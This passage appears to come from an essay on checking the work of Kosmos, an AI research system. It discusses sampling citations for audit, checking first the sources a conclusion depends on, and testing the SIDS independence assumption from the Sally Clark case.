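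Readers can rarely open every source. Kosmos links each statement to a paper or to its own code, which helps, but reading the 1,500 papers from one run would take 375 hours at 15 minutes each. Checking a random sample of 20 is a good way to find out whether bad citations are common. If one in ten didn't support its claim, the sample would include at least one such citation about 88 per cent of the time. But it would probably miss a single bad citation that ruined the conclusion, just as a sample of lines from a long proof would probably miss a single error. It makes more sense to start with the sources that the conclusion would fail without, such as the page of the infant-death report that carried the warning, or the post-mortem finding about Harry's last meal.

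Some assumptions can't be settled from any existing document, but most of them make predictions that can be tested. If two SIDS deaths in a family were independent, then among 10,000 babies born to families like the Clarks that had already lost one to SIDS, about one would die of it. With the hidden predisposition in the earlier example, about 30 would. Counting these deaths would have tested the assumption behind the multiplication, though it couldn't have decided any one case, because some of the deaths might be undetected killings. Such families could easily have been found through programmes like Care of Next Infant, which supported parents who had lost a baby to cot death and had helped Clark after Harry was born.
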